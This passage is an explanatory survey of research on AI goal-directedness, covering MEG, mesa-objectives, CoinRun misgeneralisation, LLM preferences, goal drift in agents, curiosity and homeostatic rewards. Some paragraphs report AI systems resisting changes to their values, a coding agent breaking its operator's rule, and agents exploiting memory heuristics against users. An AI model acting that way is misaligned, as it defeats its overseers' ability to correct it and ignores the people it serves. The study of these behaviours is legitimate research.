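
MEG = the highest value, over all *β*, of the average of [log *P*(*a* | *s*) − log(1/*n*)]

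where the average is over what the system actually does. For a series of choices, the terms for each choice are added together.

In the paper's example, a mouse sees cheese on its left or its right and goes towards it 80 per cent of the time. Getting the cheese has a utility of 1 and missing it −1. The best prediction gives the cheese side a probability of 0.8, so the average log probability is 0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2 = −0.50. Guessing would give log 0.5 = −0.69, and MEG is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always went to the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum, and one that moved at random would score 0. (A mouse that always ran *away* from the cheese would also score 0.69, since the measure only registers that its results are unlikely to be an accident.)

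MacDermott and colleagues tested the measure in a simulated grid of 4 by 10 squares, with a cliff along one edge and a wind that sometimes blows the agent towards it. As they made the agent's moves more random, its score fell towards zero. The score for the intended goal also fell when they enlarged the target area, because more ways of behaving would then succeed, so success was weaker evidence that the agent was aiming for the target.

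The score depends heavily on which outcomes the researcher considers. Any system that always does the same thing in the same situation gets the maximum score for the "goal" of producing its own actions. For this reason, MacDermott and colleagues say that measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it writes would not be very informative. A researcher who overlooks the right outcome may get a score that is far too low.

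The score also covers only the conditions in which the system was observed. If a lamp always hangs over the charging plate, a robot that reliably reaches both gets the same score for reaching either. MEG cannot separate a habit from a goal-directed action while the food is still good, because the rats with 100 presses and the rats with 500 both press the lever. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that changing the conditions might help distinguish true goals from spurious ones, and devaluation is one such change.

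### Looking for goal-directedness inside a model

Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, wanted a measure that was easier to compute. They compare two ways of generating a policy, one more goal-directed than the other. For instance, the first might pick a policy at random, and the second might pick one that does nearly as well as possible on some randomly chosen reward. A policy's goal-directedness is how many times more likely it is to come from the second method than from the first. In practice, they train a classifier to estimate the probability *p* that a policy came from the second method, then calculate *p*/(1 − *p*), so a policy with *p* = 0.8 scores 4.

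The first test used 10,000 small artificial worlds, each with ten situations and four possible actions. Half the policies were built to earn some reward, and half were random. The classifier's most useful clue for telling them apart was whether a policy stayed in the same situation. The policies it rated as more goal-directed stayed in place less and kept more situations within reach.

Xu and Rivera then trained copies of LLaMA-2-7B, an open language model from Meta, on maths problems. Some copies got feedback on every token (a word or piece of a word), and others on only one or ten random tokens in each text. They reasoned that sparse feedback resembles a reward that comes only at the end of a long task, and that such a reward encourages looking ahead. A classifier trained on the models' internal activity learned to tell sparse feedback from feedback on every token, and could still do so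 when the models had trained on a different set of maths problems.

This shows that the kind of feedback a model gets has a detectable effect, but that effect may not be goal-directedness, because a model that gets feedback on one random token is still learning to predict that token. Xu and Rivera call their evidence preliminary, and they did not test whether the models they rated as more goal-directed behaved differently when an outcome lost its value.

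### Is there anything objective to measure?

Both measures draw on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea of the intentional stance, which means predicting what a system will do by treating it as having beliefs and desires. In his view, people are justified in attributing goals to a system when doing so helps them predict what it will do.

The scepticism about objective measurement in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* starts from this view, on which several descriptions of a system's goals can be equally good at predicting it. The paper also gives more specific reasons for doubt:

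- A mouse that heads for cheese may want this piece, any cheese, or relief from hunger, and there is no general way to decide how finely to describe its goal.
- If there is no cheese, every mouse gets a MEG score of 0, however much it wants some.
- If two mice are after the same cheese, the best move for each depends on the other, and the calculation quickly becomes unmanageable.
- Different systems can pursue the same goal through different internal mechanisms, so there may be no common pattern inside them to find.

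In support of the last point, the paper reports training up to 1,000 simple networks, each on one of two tasks. Classifiers that examined the networks' raw weights could not tell which task a network had learned. But this is weak evidence that goals leave no trace, because the tasks involved sorting data points rather than pursuing anything, and because Xu and Rivera's classifier used activity rather than weights.

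The point about the cheese is stronger, but experiments can partly answer it. In Adams and Dickinson's study, the control rats, which had an aversion to the free food, pressed more than the rats with an aversion to the lever's food. That difference would be hard to explain if the rats had been pressing for food of any kind. Each experiment can rule out some alternative descriptions, though no series of experiments could rule out all of them.

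A realist about goals holds that a goal is an internal state that helps to cause behaviour, whether or not anyone finds it useful to say so. The realist can point out that the model-free and model-based robots already differed when they were behaving identically, before the packs became useless. The choice of test affected only whether anyone would notice the difference. Even a MEG score is objective in a limited way, since two researchers who agree on the utility function and the environment should get the same number.

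A follower of Dennett can accept all these results and say that they are simply more behaviour to predict. He and a realist would still disagree about cases such as the giant table of responses, which would pass the devaluation test if it had the right entries. Dennett's follower could then treat the table as having a goal, but the realist would want to know whether anything inside it stands for the outcome and affects what it does. The devaluation test cannot settle this, because it only measures behaviour.

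### Whose goal does a passed test reveal?

If a system passes the devaluation test, its action depends on what the action leads to and on how much it values that outcome now, which is good evidence that it has a goal. But the test does not show where the value came from. The model-based robot went to the socket because a useless pack had lowered a number in its memory, and it would have switched just as quickly if the engineer had typed in the 0 instead. Even a planning program that has learned nothing can pass, using a map and a list of values from its programmer.

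Experiments on people and animals seldom test whether a goal is the subject's own either. Molinaro and Collins (2023), in *A goal-centric outlook on learning*, point out that most studies train or instruct participants to pursue goals the experimenter has chosen, and that in AI an engineer usually sets the reward. The experimenters chose the rats' lever and pellets, but they did not give the rats their need for food. A student in the money experiment who stopped pressing a key once it cost her money was probably acting on her own interest in money, but she could have passed the test in the same way if she had been earning it for someone else.

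## What do trained AI systems turn out to pursue?

The warehouse robot learned to reach the thing its engineer rewarded. But a trained system can also pursue something its designers neither wanted nor rewarded, which would count against the idea that designers simply write a system's goals into it.

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, a 2019 paper by Evan Hubinger and colleagues, introduced terms for this possibility. The base objective is the measure that training uses to adjust a system, and a mesa-objective is a different objective that the trained system may contain. The paper compares this with evolution, which favours whatever leaves more descendants but produced people who use contraception. Training likewise keeps a system that scores well on the base objective, even if the system is pursuing something else that only coincides with it.

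Hubinger and colleagues apply the term only to systems that search through possible actions or plans and rate them against an objective represented inside the system. The robot that worked out the current worth of a battery pack did this on a tiny scale, while the robot that acted on stored values did not. In a looser sense, a learned objective is any outcome that training has organised a system's behaviour to bring about, whether or not it searches.

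### The coin at the end of the level

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to play CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. The agent earned a reward only for getting the coin, which was always at the far right of the level during training. When the researchers then put the coin in random places, the agent still handled the obstacles skilfully, but it often went past the coin and continued to the end of the level. They called this goal misgeneralisation because the agent's abilities carried over to the new levels but it pursued the wrong goal.

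The owner of Wiener's bottle factory asked for the wrong thing. Langosco and colleagues rewarded exactly what they wanted, and training still left room for another target. A small calculation shows how. Suppose the agent runs right when a score is positive and left when it is negative, and that

score = *a* × *c* + *b*

where *c* is 1 if the coin is to the right and −1 if it is to the left. The weight *a* is the pull of the coin, and *b* is a fixed tendency to run right. In training the coin is always to the right, so the score is always *a* + *b*. Rewards for running right push this sum up, but they do not determine how it divides between the two weights.

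| Policy | *a* | *b* | Score with the coin to the right | Score with the coin to the left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seeks the coin | 6 | 0 | 6 | −6 |
| Mixed | 3 | 3 | 6 | 0 |
| Runs right | 0 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

All three policies earn the same reward in training. Which one the network learns depends on things like its starting weights and how easily it can detect a coin in the picture. The same ambiguity exists in real networks, which have far more weights. The reward only changes the weights and is not one of the agent's inputs, so the trained policy can do well without representing the reward or the coin.

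It is less clear that the agent had the goal of reaching the end of the level, because it may just have had a habit of running right. Researchers could test this with levels where the only route to the end leads left for a while. An agent aiming for the end would go left, while one with the habit would keep pushing against the wall.

Theories of goals give different answers about the CoinRun agent, as they do about the robot that trained under a lamp. On Butlin's historical account, the coin is the agent's goal, and the agent pursues it badly. CoinRun is an example of an unintended goal only if an agent's goal depends on what its current policy would do in new situations.

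### Do language models have preferences?

Researchers cannot move a coin for a language model, but they can offer it choices. *Utility Engineering* (2025) describes models' choices between pairs of outcomes by giving each outcome an average utility, *μ*, and a variance, *σ*², which allows for some inconsistency. In a standard model of this kind, the probability of choosing A over B is

*P*(A over B) = Φ((*μ*(A) − *μ*(B)) / √(*σ*²(A) + *σ*²(B)))

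where Φ is the cumulative normal curve, which turns any number into a probability. If A has an average utility of 1, B has 0, and each has a variance of 0.5, the model will choose A about 84 per cent of the time. The better such a formula fits, the more coherent the preferences are. *Utility Engineering* found that larger models' preferences fitted better and contained fewer cycles, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A.

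These were stated preferences, which the models did not have to act on. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) had 20 models from ten providers choose tasks and then carry them out. In one experiment, each model chose between a batch of items and a batch twice as long. The models chose the shorter batch more often for tedious tasks, such as converting temperatures, than for creative ones, such as writing metaphors, and this difference was larger in more capable models.

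In another experiment, the models chose which of two questions to answer. They avoided questions whose honest answers would be unwelcome, and nearly all of them favoured what the researchers call "leisure" questions. The researchers wrote these by telling models to produce whatever they liked, then working backwards to questions that would elicit similar text. The most popular type of question would typically be chosen over the least popular 97 per cent of the time.

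Wang and colleagues call many of these preferences emergent, because training objectives do not easily explain them. For example, developers often reward models for doing tedious work. But models first learn from human writing, which contains plenty of complaints about such work, so a model may be playing a learned role, choosing as the people in its training text would. The result for leisure questions may simply reflect writing quality, because a language model wrote those questions while the others came from Quora, and the models preferred well-written questions in general.

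The choices were not always stable either. Several models strongly tended to pick an option because of its position in the list, and Wang and colleagues had to correct for this. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) similarly distinguishes coherence about economic content from indifference to irrelevant features, and a model can be coherent about economic content while irrelevant features still affect its choices.

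### Do preferred outcomes motivate the models?

A model can prefer one of two options without having that outcome as a goal. If the outcome were its goal, one would expect the model to act to bring it about. Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested this with seven models in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*.

The researchers first had each model choose between outcomes, such as saving the lives of people from various countries, and fitted a ranking to its choices. The rankings predicted choices that the researchers had held back with an average accuracy of 94 per cent. The researchers then gave the models writing tasks framed as a competition. If a model's essay or translation won, a sponsor would pay for a certain outcome. That outcome came from either the top third or the bottom third of the model's ranking. Other models judged the results without knowing which outcome was at stake.

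| What the prompt varied | How often the judges preferred the first version |
|---|---|
| An outcome the model ranked high, against one it ranked low | 51.2% |
| An appeal to make a strong effort, against no appeal | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer or translator, against "skilled" | 61.2% |
| A harmful outcome, against no outcome | 40.5% |

The models' own preferences had no reliable effect on their behaviour, although instructions and roles did. The experiment resembles devaluation, in that the outcome changed in value but the behaviour stayed the same. The result for harmful outcomes shows that the models took the prize into account, but the researchers had picked causes that developers had probably trained the models to avoid.

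This is strong evidence against treating a coherent ranking as a set of goals, but it does not show that the models have no goals. A conscientious translator would do equally good work whichever charity received the prize money. If a model's main learned objective is to do the task well, that could outweigh its preferences about the prize. Zhou and Ackerman also cite a study by Slama and colleagues in which preferences predicted advice about donations and refusals to answer, but had mixed or no effects on task performance.

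Behaviour that protects a preference would be better evidence of a goal. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, mention a 2024 study by Ryan Greenblatt and colleagues in which language models sometimes tried to prevent changes to their values, though no prompt told them to. If a model acts a certain way to keep training from changing it, its behaviour is instrumental. But its developer may have deliberately trained in the values it protects. The model may also be playing a familiar character from fiction, the machine that guards its values. To distinguish a goal from role-play, an experimenter could check whether the resistance depends on what the change would lead to, and whether it continues when the prompt gives the model another character to play.

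### Weights, context and notes

Much of what a deployed agent does depends on information outside its frozen weights. The context window is the text the model can use when it produces its next output. It includes the system prompt, which contains the operator's standing instructions, the conversation so far, and the results of any tools the agent has used. Notes are files or database entries, such as the episodes and skills that SimSkill stores. The surrounding software saves them and can put them back into the context window in a later session.

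Suppose a language-model agent orders supplies for a warehouse and gradually starts buying the cheapest goods instead of the ones the owner asked for. If the cause is in the context window, starting a new session will stop the behaviour. If it is in the agent's notes, the behaviour will return in new sessions until somebody edits or deletes the notes. If it is in the weights, neither fix will work, and engineers will have to retrain or replace the model.

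A longer memory does not by itself give an agent a new objective. *Artificial Id* (2026) observes that agents with persistent memory typically still organise their behaviour around tasks that others give them. It proposes adding a separate drive that could change with experience and influence whether the agent continues, stops or changes course.

### Goal drift over long tasks

Arike and colleagues studied goal drift, an agent's tendency to move away from the objective it was given. In their simulation, a language model manages investments for a firm called Apex Capital. The system prompt gives it a goal, such as maximising profits or minimising the carbon emissions of the companies it invests in. The two goals require different stocks, so the researchers can tell which goal each purchase serves. Emails from unhappy stakeholders and news about rival firms then push the agent towards the other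 goal, without directly instructing it to switch.

One of their scores compares the share of its budget that the agent invests in line with its goal, with and without these pressures. If the share falls from 80 per cent to 60, the drift is 0.2. When the prompt only stated the goal, four models from 2024 drifted by 0.51 to 0.93 if the goal was to maximise profits and by 0.25 to 0.37 if it was to minimise emissions. Telling them that the assigned goal was their "one and only goal", and to ignore the other, removed most of the drift.

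In a harder version, the researchers prompted the agent to seek profits for a while so that it could cut emissions later. They were looking for early signs of intrinsification, their term for a system adopting an instrumental goal as a permanent one. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 steps of seeking profits. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's purchases never drifted in 240 runs, although after 64 steps it was sometimes slow to sell the old stocks.

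To find out why models drifted, Arike and colleagues replaced the profit-seeking phase with one equally long message that repeated a single token. Most models then drifted much less, so the distance from the original instruction was not the main cause. When the researchers kept the user's messages but replaced all the model's replies with random strings, drift increased with the number of random replies. They tentatively conclude that the models were continuing the pattern of their earlier behaviour.

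If that is right, the drift looks more like a habit than like intrinsification. A model that copies nonsense from its context gets a high drift score because it stops investing properly, but that is no reason to think it has acquired the goal of writing nonsense. A high score shows that an agent has stopped pursuing the goal in its prompt, which can happen without the agent gaining a new goal.

### When an agent inherits a record

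Newer models did better on the original test. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) found in *Inherited Goal Drift* that models such as GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept almost perfectly to the goal of maximising profits through 30 steps of pressure. But when each model took over a session in which GPT-4o mini had already drifted, Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued the drift, and only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the goal in the system prompt. Most models recovered much better in a simulated emergency room, where they had the simpler task of sorting patients, so the effect depends heavily on the setting.

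Menon and colleagues also changed the system prompt partway through, so that an agent that had spent 15 steps maximising profits was now told to minimise emissions. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept seeking profits. This goal came from the old prompt, by way of the record of what the models had done under it. Memory can therefore preserve a goal after the instruction is gone, and someone who saw only the new prompt might think the goal was the model's own.

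Trained values can also lead an agent to break its instructions. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents 12 requests in a row and a rule that favoured one value over another, then used comments in the code to argue against the rule. When the rule put efficiency ahead of security, GPT-5 mini broke it increasingly often, and by the ninth request it did so in every run. It resisted comments that argued for putting efficiency ahead of security.

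The agent moved in a particular direction, so this looks more like a learned objective than drift towards nonsense does. But developers train models to care about security, so the agent may have been putting its developer's aims ahead of its user's. Some of the comments also looked like official notices from auditors or security reviewers, and an agent could have followed them because it took them as the organisation's real wishes. The first of these explanations fits the results for Grok Code Fast 1 less well, since comments persuaded it to break a rule that protected privacy.

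### What stored notes change

Notes can carry such effects from one session to the next. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) uses "goal drift" to mean an agent's shift away from its original instructions, caused by biases that build up in its memory. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) found that memory alone could weaken an agent's safety behaviour, and that agents could come to exploit rules of thumb from their records that had been associated with high success, even when following them did not serve the user. This is the same problem as in CoinRun, except that the learned association is stored in notes rather than weights.

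In *Layered Mutability*, Tallam (2026) tested whether restoring an agent's instructions would undo the changes caused by its memory. A file described the agent as careful and aware of uncertainty. Tallam replaced this with a description that favoured quick, decisive answers, and let the agent store memories of users who rewarded speed and confidence. He then restored the original description but kept the memories. Another model rated how strongly the agent's answers showed the quick, decisive style.

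| Condition | Strength of the decisive style |
|---|---|
| Original description, no memories | 2.0 |
| New description, no memories | 7.0 |
| New description, with memories | 7.0 |
| Original description restored, memories kept | 5.4 |

Changing the description had raised the rating by 5 points, and 3.4 of these (68 per cent) remained after the original description was restored. The experiment used five test tasks and one family of models, and it measured a style of answering rather than a goal. It also had no control agent that met the same users but kept the original description throughout. Such an agent might have become just as decisive because its notes recorded that its users liked quick answers. The result shows that notes can outlast the instructions under which an agent wrote them, but the agent may still have been doing what it thought its users wanted.

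### New goals from given ones

Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil (2024), in *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models*, describe how memory could do more than this. They hold that every autonomous system starts with goals that its designer, or metaphorically nature, has set for it. In their view, a system is an agent if it can develop *new* goals while pursuing the given ones. For example, a capuchin monkey that wants food learns from other monkeys to crack things open with a stone. It may then try to crack open any object it finds, including kinds it has never seen another monkey open.

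On this account, three factors shape an agent's actions and goals: its accessible history (what it has learned and achieved as an individual), its repertoire of possible actions, which can grow, and its environment. The agent's actions change all three. A new goal is "authentic" because it results from the path this particular agent has taken.

They judged that the language models of the time were not yet agents, but they thought the design of the generative agents that Park and colleagues described in 2023 was promising. These are 25 characters in a simulated town called Smallville. Each starts with a "seed memory", a paragraph about its identity, job and relationships, and adds what it does and sees to this record. Before acting, it retrieves the relevant parts. A few times a day it also summarises its memories, and these summaries guide its later plans. For example, a character who has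 done a lot with music might record that it likes music. In one run, the researchers prompted a character to organise a Valentine's party. She invited others, some of them passed on the invitation, and several changed their plans for the day.

Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil contrast these characters with Coscientist, a system that designs and runs chemistry experiments using tools such as web search and laboratory equipment. Coscientist can act in the physical world, but it starts again from the same instructions after each experiment. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil propose combining its tools with the Smallville characters' memory and letting the system write new tools for itself.

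The account explains well how an agent's history can produce plans that nobody specified, but it is less convincing about goals. If the monkey cracks open a new object to find food, it has a new means to an old goal, just as the warehouse robot did when it learned to push the door. Cracking things open would be a terminal goal only if the monkey kept doing it with no prospect of food, and did it for its own sake rather than out of habit. The party guests also formed new plans, but these came from an invitation that began with the researchers' prompt. Park and colleagues compared the characters to animated Disney figures and said that their behaviour did not imply genuine agency.

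The reflections are also summaries of what a character has done, not decisions about what it should want. Ward argues that being a person includes being able to assess and change one's own goals. He knew of no work that had tested AI systems for this ability.

### From unintended to original

If a system has a goal its designer didn't intend, that is good evidence that the designer didn't write the goal into it. If the CoinRun agent has the goal of reaching the end of the level, Langosco and colleagues neither specified nor wanted that goal. Samuel could still say that nothing came out that they had not put in, because they put the coin on the right in every training level. But they put in an arrangement of levels, and the goal came from how that arrangement affected learning.

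However, an unintended goal is not necessarily an original one. A thermostat with a faulty sensor may keep a room at 23 degrees when the dial is set to 20. Nobody wanted 23 degrees, but hardly anyone would say the thermostat chose that temperature for itself.

Calling a learned goal original requires evidence that the system's behaviour is organised around that outcome, and is not just a habit, a role or the remains of an earlier instruction. The system must also pursue the outcome for more than its usefulness in achieving a goal that somebody gave it, and must have the goal independently of its makers' purposes. The CoinRun agent is a borderline case for this last condition. It runs to the end of the level only because the researchers trained it to collect coins, but running there does not serve their purposes. Whether its goal is derived depends on whether the goal's origin or the purposes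 it serves matter.

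## Do curiosity or bodily needs make a system's goals intrinsic?

The warehouse robot earns a reward when current flows because an engineer decided that charging counts as success. The researchers who trained the CoinRun agent made the same kind of decision about coins. An engineer can also reward a system for learning something, or for keeping an internal quantity such as its energy near a healthy level. The resulting goals can seem to belong to the system because the reward depends on its own condition rather than on a task.

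### Rewards for surprise

Psychologists introduced the idea of intrinsic motivation to explain behaviour that drives like hunger could not. Baldassarre mentions animals that spontaneously worked on puzzles, and others that learned a response when all it brought them was a light coming on. In 1991, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber turned the idea into a method for machines. In the simplest version, a system learns to predict what it will observe next, and its reward is the size of its mistake:

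reward = (*x* − *p*)²

where *x* is what the system observes and *p* is what it predicted. Such a system heads for whatever it cannot yet predict and moves on as its predictions improve.

This goes wrong when something can't be predicted. Say the robot has found a switch that always turns on a lamp, and a screen that goes black or white at random. It records "on" and "white" as 1, "off" and "black" as 0, and starts by predicting 0.5 for both. After each visit to the switch, its prediction for the lamp moves halfway to 1. For the screen, the best prediction remains 0.5, which is always wrong by 0.5.

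| Visit | Error for the lamp | Error for the screen | Progress on the lamp | Progress on the screen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | – | – |
| 2 | 0.063 | 0.25 | 0.188 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.016 | 0.25 | 0.047 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.004 | 0.25 | 0.012 | 0 |

If the error is the reward, the screen soon pays far more than the switch and never stops paying, so the robot ends up watching random noise. Researchers call this the noisy-TV problem. Schmidhuber's remedy was to reward learning progress instead:

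reward = earlier error − later error

The robot now gets no reward from the screen and less and less from the switch, so it eventually leaves both. Real prediction errors vary from one visit to the next, so in practice a system has to compare averages over many visits. It therefore needs a memory of how well it used to predict.

Baldassarre points out that hunger returns whenever the body has used up its food, whereas curiosity about a particular fact ends once the system has learned it and returns only if the system forgets it.

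### Playing Mario without a score

In *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* (2017), Deepak Pathak and colleagues trained an agent on Super Mario Bros. with no reward from the game, only a reward for prediction errors. The agent still learned to get through more than 30 per cent of the first level. It also learned to dodge or kill enemies, although nobody rewarded it for staying alive. The researchers suggest this is because an agent that keeps dying sees only a small part of the game, which it can soon predict.

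To reduce the problem of noise, their agent predicts only the features of the picture that are connected with its own actions. When they filled 40 per cent of the screen with random noise in another game, this agent still reached its target, while one that predicted every pixel did much worse. But the filter does not help if the agent can control the noise. In 2018, Yuri Burda and colleagues put a television in a simulated maze and let curious agents change the channel. The agents then took much longer to learn to reach the end.

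The Mario agent learned to avoid death, a goal nobody specified, because staying alive helped it find surprises. Survival was only instrumental, since the same reward would have trained the agent to seek death if dying had led to an endless supply of new scenes.

### Choosing what to practise

A reward for surprise makes a system explore but does not give it a particular outcome to achieve. Some learning systems also generate their own targets. In 2018, Ashvin Nair and colleagues described a robot arm that learns to generate images like those its camera has recorded. It selects one of these generated images and practises moving objects until the camera's view matches it. After this practice, a user can give it a picture of the result they want.

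A robot can also use learning progress to choose among targets. Baldassarre cites a 2016 system by Santucci and colleagues that selects which skill to train by how much it is improving at each. Suppose a robot's success rate has recently risen from 20 to 50 per cent at opening a drawer, but stayed at 95 per cent at pressing a button and at 0 at reaching the ceiling. It will practise opening the drawer, because that is the only skill that is improving.

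A practice target is a goal by the definition used here, and the robot chose it itself. But it chose by a rule that rewards improvement, and engineers usually want that improvement for their own reasons. For example, Baldassarre describes a competition in which a simulated robot first plays freely with some objects. The organisers then test what it learned by asking it to recreate certain arrangements of them.

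### The evolutionary reply

One objection is that a person still wrote the formula for curiosity. Satinder Singh, Andrew Barto and colleagues answered it in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (2010) by comparing designers with evolution. Animals did not choose what they find rewarding either; they inherited it from ancestors whose rewards led them to behave in ways that left more offspring.

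The researchers imitated this process in simulations. They separated an agent's fitness, which scores its whole life, from its reward, which it learns from moment by moment. Then they searched a large set of reward formulas for the one that gave agents the highest fitness. In one simulation, fitness depended only on eating, and agents had to open boxes to get food. The boxes were all empty during the first half of each agent's life. The best formula still rewarded opening them, so young agents did what an observer would have called playing, and they had mastered opening boxes by the time it became useful.

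This is a good answer to anyone who thinks a goal cannot be original if the reward behind it came from outside the learner. By that standard, hunger would not give an animal original goals either. The answer is weaker against the narrower objection that engineers, unlike evolution, have purposes for what they produce. Singh and colleagues also chose what counted as fitness, so their search still depended on a human decision, though at an earlier step.

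### Reward as the relief of a need

Hunger differs from curiosity in an important way. A body that ignores its needs stops working, so there seems to be a reason for the reward besides somebody's decision. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, give a mathematical account of such rewards. Homeostasis is the process by which a body keeps quantities like temperature and blood sugar within narrow limits. Each quantity has a set point, *h\**, which is its ideal level. In the simplest case, the drive, *D*, is the distance between the present level, *h*, and the set point, and the reward for an outcome is how much it reduces that distance:

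*D*(*h*) = |*h\** − *h*|

reward = *D*(*h*) − *D*(*h* + *k*)

where *k* is the amount the outcome adds. Take a set point of 10 and a portion of food that adds 3.

| Level before eating | Distance before | Distance after | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| 8 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 9 | 1 | 2 | −1 |
| 10 | 0 | 3 | −3 |

The same food has a reward value of 3 for a hungry animal and −3 for a full one. *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* uses this kind of formula for salt appetite, and also treats an outcome as punishing when the animal is already at its set point.

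The general formula can handle several needs at once:

*D* = (sum of |*h\** − *h*|^*n* over all needs)^(1/*m*)

Keramati and Gutkin get more realistic behaviour when *n* > *m* > 1. With *n* = 4 and *m* = 2, for example, the portion of food is worth 15 at level 6 but 27 at level 4, so food is more rewarding to a hungrier animal. If the animal at level 6 is also 4 units short of water, the food is worth only about 6.6, because the thirst remains. *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (2025) mentions a variant in which separate sub-agents each learn about one need and compete over the next action.

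If reward is defined this way, an animal that falls from level 10 to level 4 and then returns to 10 loses 6 and gains 6, so its rewards add up to 0, the same as if it had stayed at 10. It would have no reason to avoid nearly starving, as long as it ate later. With a discount factor of 0.9 for the later gain, the total becomes −6 + 5.4 = −0.6, so staying at 10 is better. Keramati and Gutkin prove that, with any such discounting, the policy that maximizes reward also minimizes the discounted total of deviations.

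Learning lets a system act before a need arises. Keramati and Gutkin describe an experiment in which animals received a distinctive cue before a daily injection of alcohol, which lowers body temperature. Their temperature dropped significantly on the first day, but the drop gradually disappeared over eight days. On the ninth day, the cue came without the alcohol and their temperature rose above normal, because they had learned to warm up in advance. A simulated agent with the homeostatic reward learned the same response, since warming up early kept it closer to its set point later.

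The theory also fits the rats that kept pressing a lever until they had tasted the food while less hungry. The value of food changes as soon as hunger does, but an agent that acts on stored values may still have to learn how rewarding pressing is at the new level of hunger.

None of this explains why the set point should be 10. An engineer could set it to 3, and the robot would keep its battery at 3 just as reliably, even if its motors ran badly at that level. *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (2025) therefore stresses that homeostatic quantities are not arbitrary, because the agent's survival and functioning depend on them.

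### Robots that can fall apart

Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio proposed building that dependence into machines in *Homeostasis and Soft Robotics in the Design of Feeling Machines* (2019). They complained that defining intelligence as the ability to achieve goals leaves open whose goals these are. They proposed a robot made of soft, easily damaged materials full of sensors, which would monitor the condition of its own body and act to preserve it. They hoped such a machine might come to care about what it does, because it would have something to lose.

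*Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* usefully defines vulnerability as an agent's condition affecting its ability to look after that condition. A robot with a weak battery might drive more slowly and so have more trouble reaching the charger. A number labelled "hunger" that affects nothing except the reward does not make a robot vulnerable in this sense.

*The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* (2025) cites simulations in support of this approach. In one, agents went straight to food when their energy was low and explored in varied ways when it was not. Another study tested whether agents with needs would help each other. Agents did not help when they could only see their partner's condition, but they did when their own drive included the partner's distance from its set point. This is evidence that needs can produce flexible behaviour, but it also shows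 how much that behaviour still depends on the designers' formula, since the agents helped only when the designers had added a term for the partner's needs.

A reward signal may not be necessary. *Sensorimotor Contingencies and The Sensorimotor Approach to Cognition* (2025) describes agents that try to maintain something like a hunger level as they move around, and that can settle into very good behaviour without explicit reinforcement.

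### Does the activity keep the system in existence?

Froese and Ziemke (2009) argue in *Enactive artificial intelligence* that adding needs to a robot is not enough to make its goals intrinsic. They discuss a robot with two extra inputs meant to represent hunger and thirst. These inputs affect what the robot does, but Froese and Ziemke think that saying it wants to drink is at best a metaphor. In their view, the designer has only made the path from sensors to motors more complicated, and the labels "hunger" and "thirst" mean something only to the people who read them.

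Froese and Ziemke belong to the enactive approach, a school of cognitive science that traces the mind to the activity by which living things keep themselves alive. They borrow the philosopher Hans Jonas's contrast between an organism and a homing torpedo. An organism exists only as long as it keeps working, so its activity matters to it in a way that the torpedo's cannot. The torpedo exists whether or not its guidance system is running, just as a robot with a flat battery is still the same robot.

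Froese and Ziemke argue that a system can have goals of its own only if it has what they call constitutive autonomy. This means that its processes depend on one another and together maintain it as a distinct thing, under conditions that would otherwise break it up. The standard example is a living cell. The chemical reactions inside it build its membrane, and without the membrane the chemicals would drift apart and the reactions would stop.

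Constitutive autonomy gives a system only a crude standard, by which anything that does not destroy it is equally good. By that standard, a starving cell would be doing as well as a well-fed one until it died. Froese and Ziemke therefore add Ezequiel Di Paolo's requirement of adaptivity, which means that the system must detect whether it is drifting towards the limits of what it can survive, and act to move away from them.

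They illustrate why they want both requirements with a robot that has to keep moving on a table without falling off. An experimenter could add a rule that the robot must stay on one half of the table. If it crosses the middle, it fails by the experimenter's standard, but nothing about the robot has changed for the worse. Any standard that someone imposes on a system from outside seems to have this weakness.

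Still, the example shows only that some standards come from outside the system, not that self-maintenance is the only possible source of a system's own standards. Froese and Ziemke admit that this part of Jonas's view does not follow by strict logic, and they ask readers to judge it by the coherence of the whole theory. In *Normativity, Autonomy, and Agency*, Lenny Moss (2024) similarly worries that if biologists start by treating agency as what distinguishes organisms, and then explain it by a feature that organisms have, they may have decided in advance that only organisms can be agents.

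In *The Ontology of Organismic Agency*, Desmond and Huneman doubt that biologists should take organisms' goals literally. They think biologists need explanations that mention goals because rational beings cannot help seeing organisms as agents, and that agency is not a property like mass. If they are right, self-maintenance may explain why people attribute goals to cells but not to torpedoes, without showing that cells literally have goals.

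### Barandiaran and Rama's conditions

Barandiaran and Rama (2025), in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, apply the idea of self-maintenance to behaviour to explain how an action can fail. Some theories treat a goal as an attractor, a state towards which a system tends to move, as a ball rolls to the bottom of a bowl. These theories leave no room for failure, because wherever the system ends up would be its goal. They would also make death every organism's ultimate goal, since every organism eventually dies.

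Their own account has conditions for how an action starts, continues and ends:

- **Initiation.** The goal must shape the behaviour from the start. Someone who finds a 50-euro note while out walking was not walking in order to find it, but does bend down in order to pick it up.
- **Modulatory execution.** The agent must be able to correct for disturbances, or switch to another method if something blocks its way.
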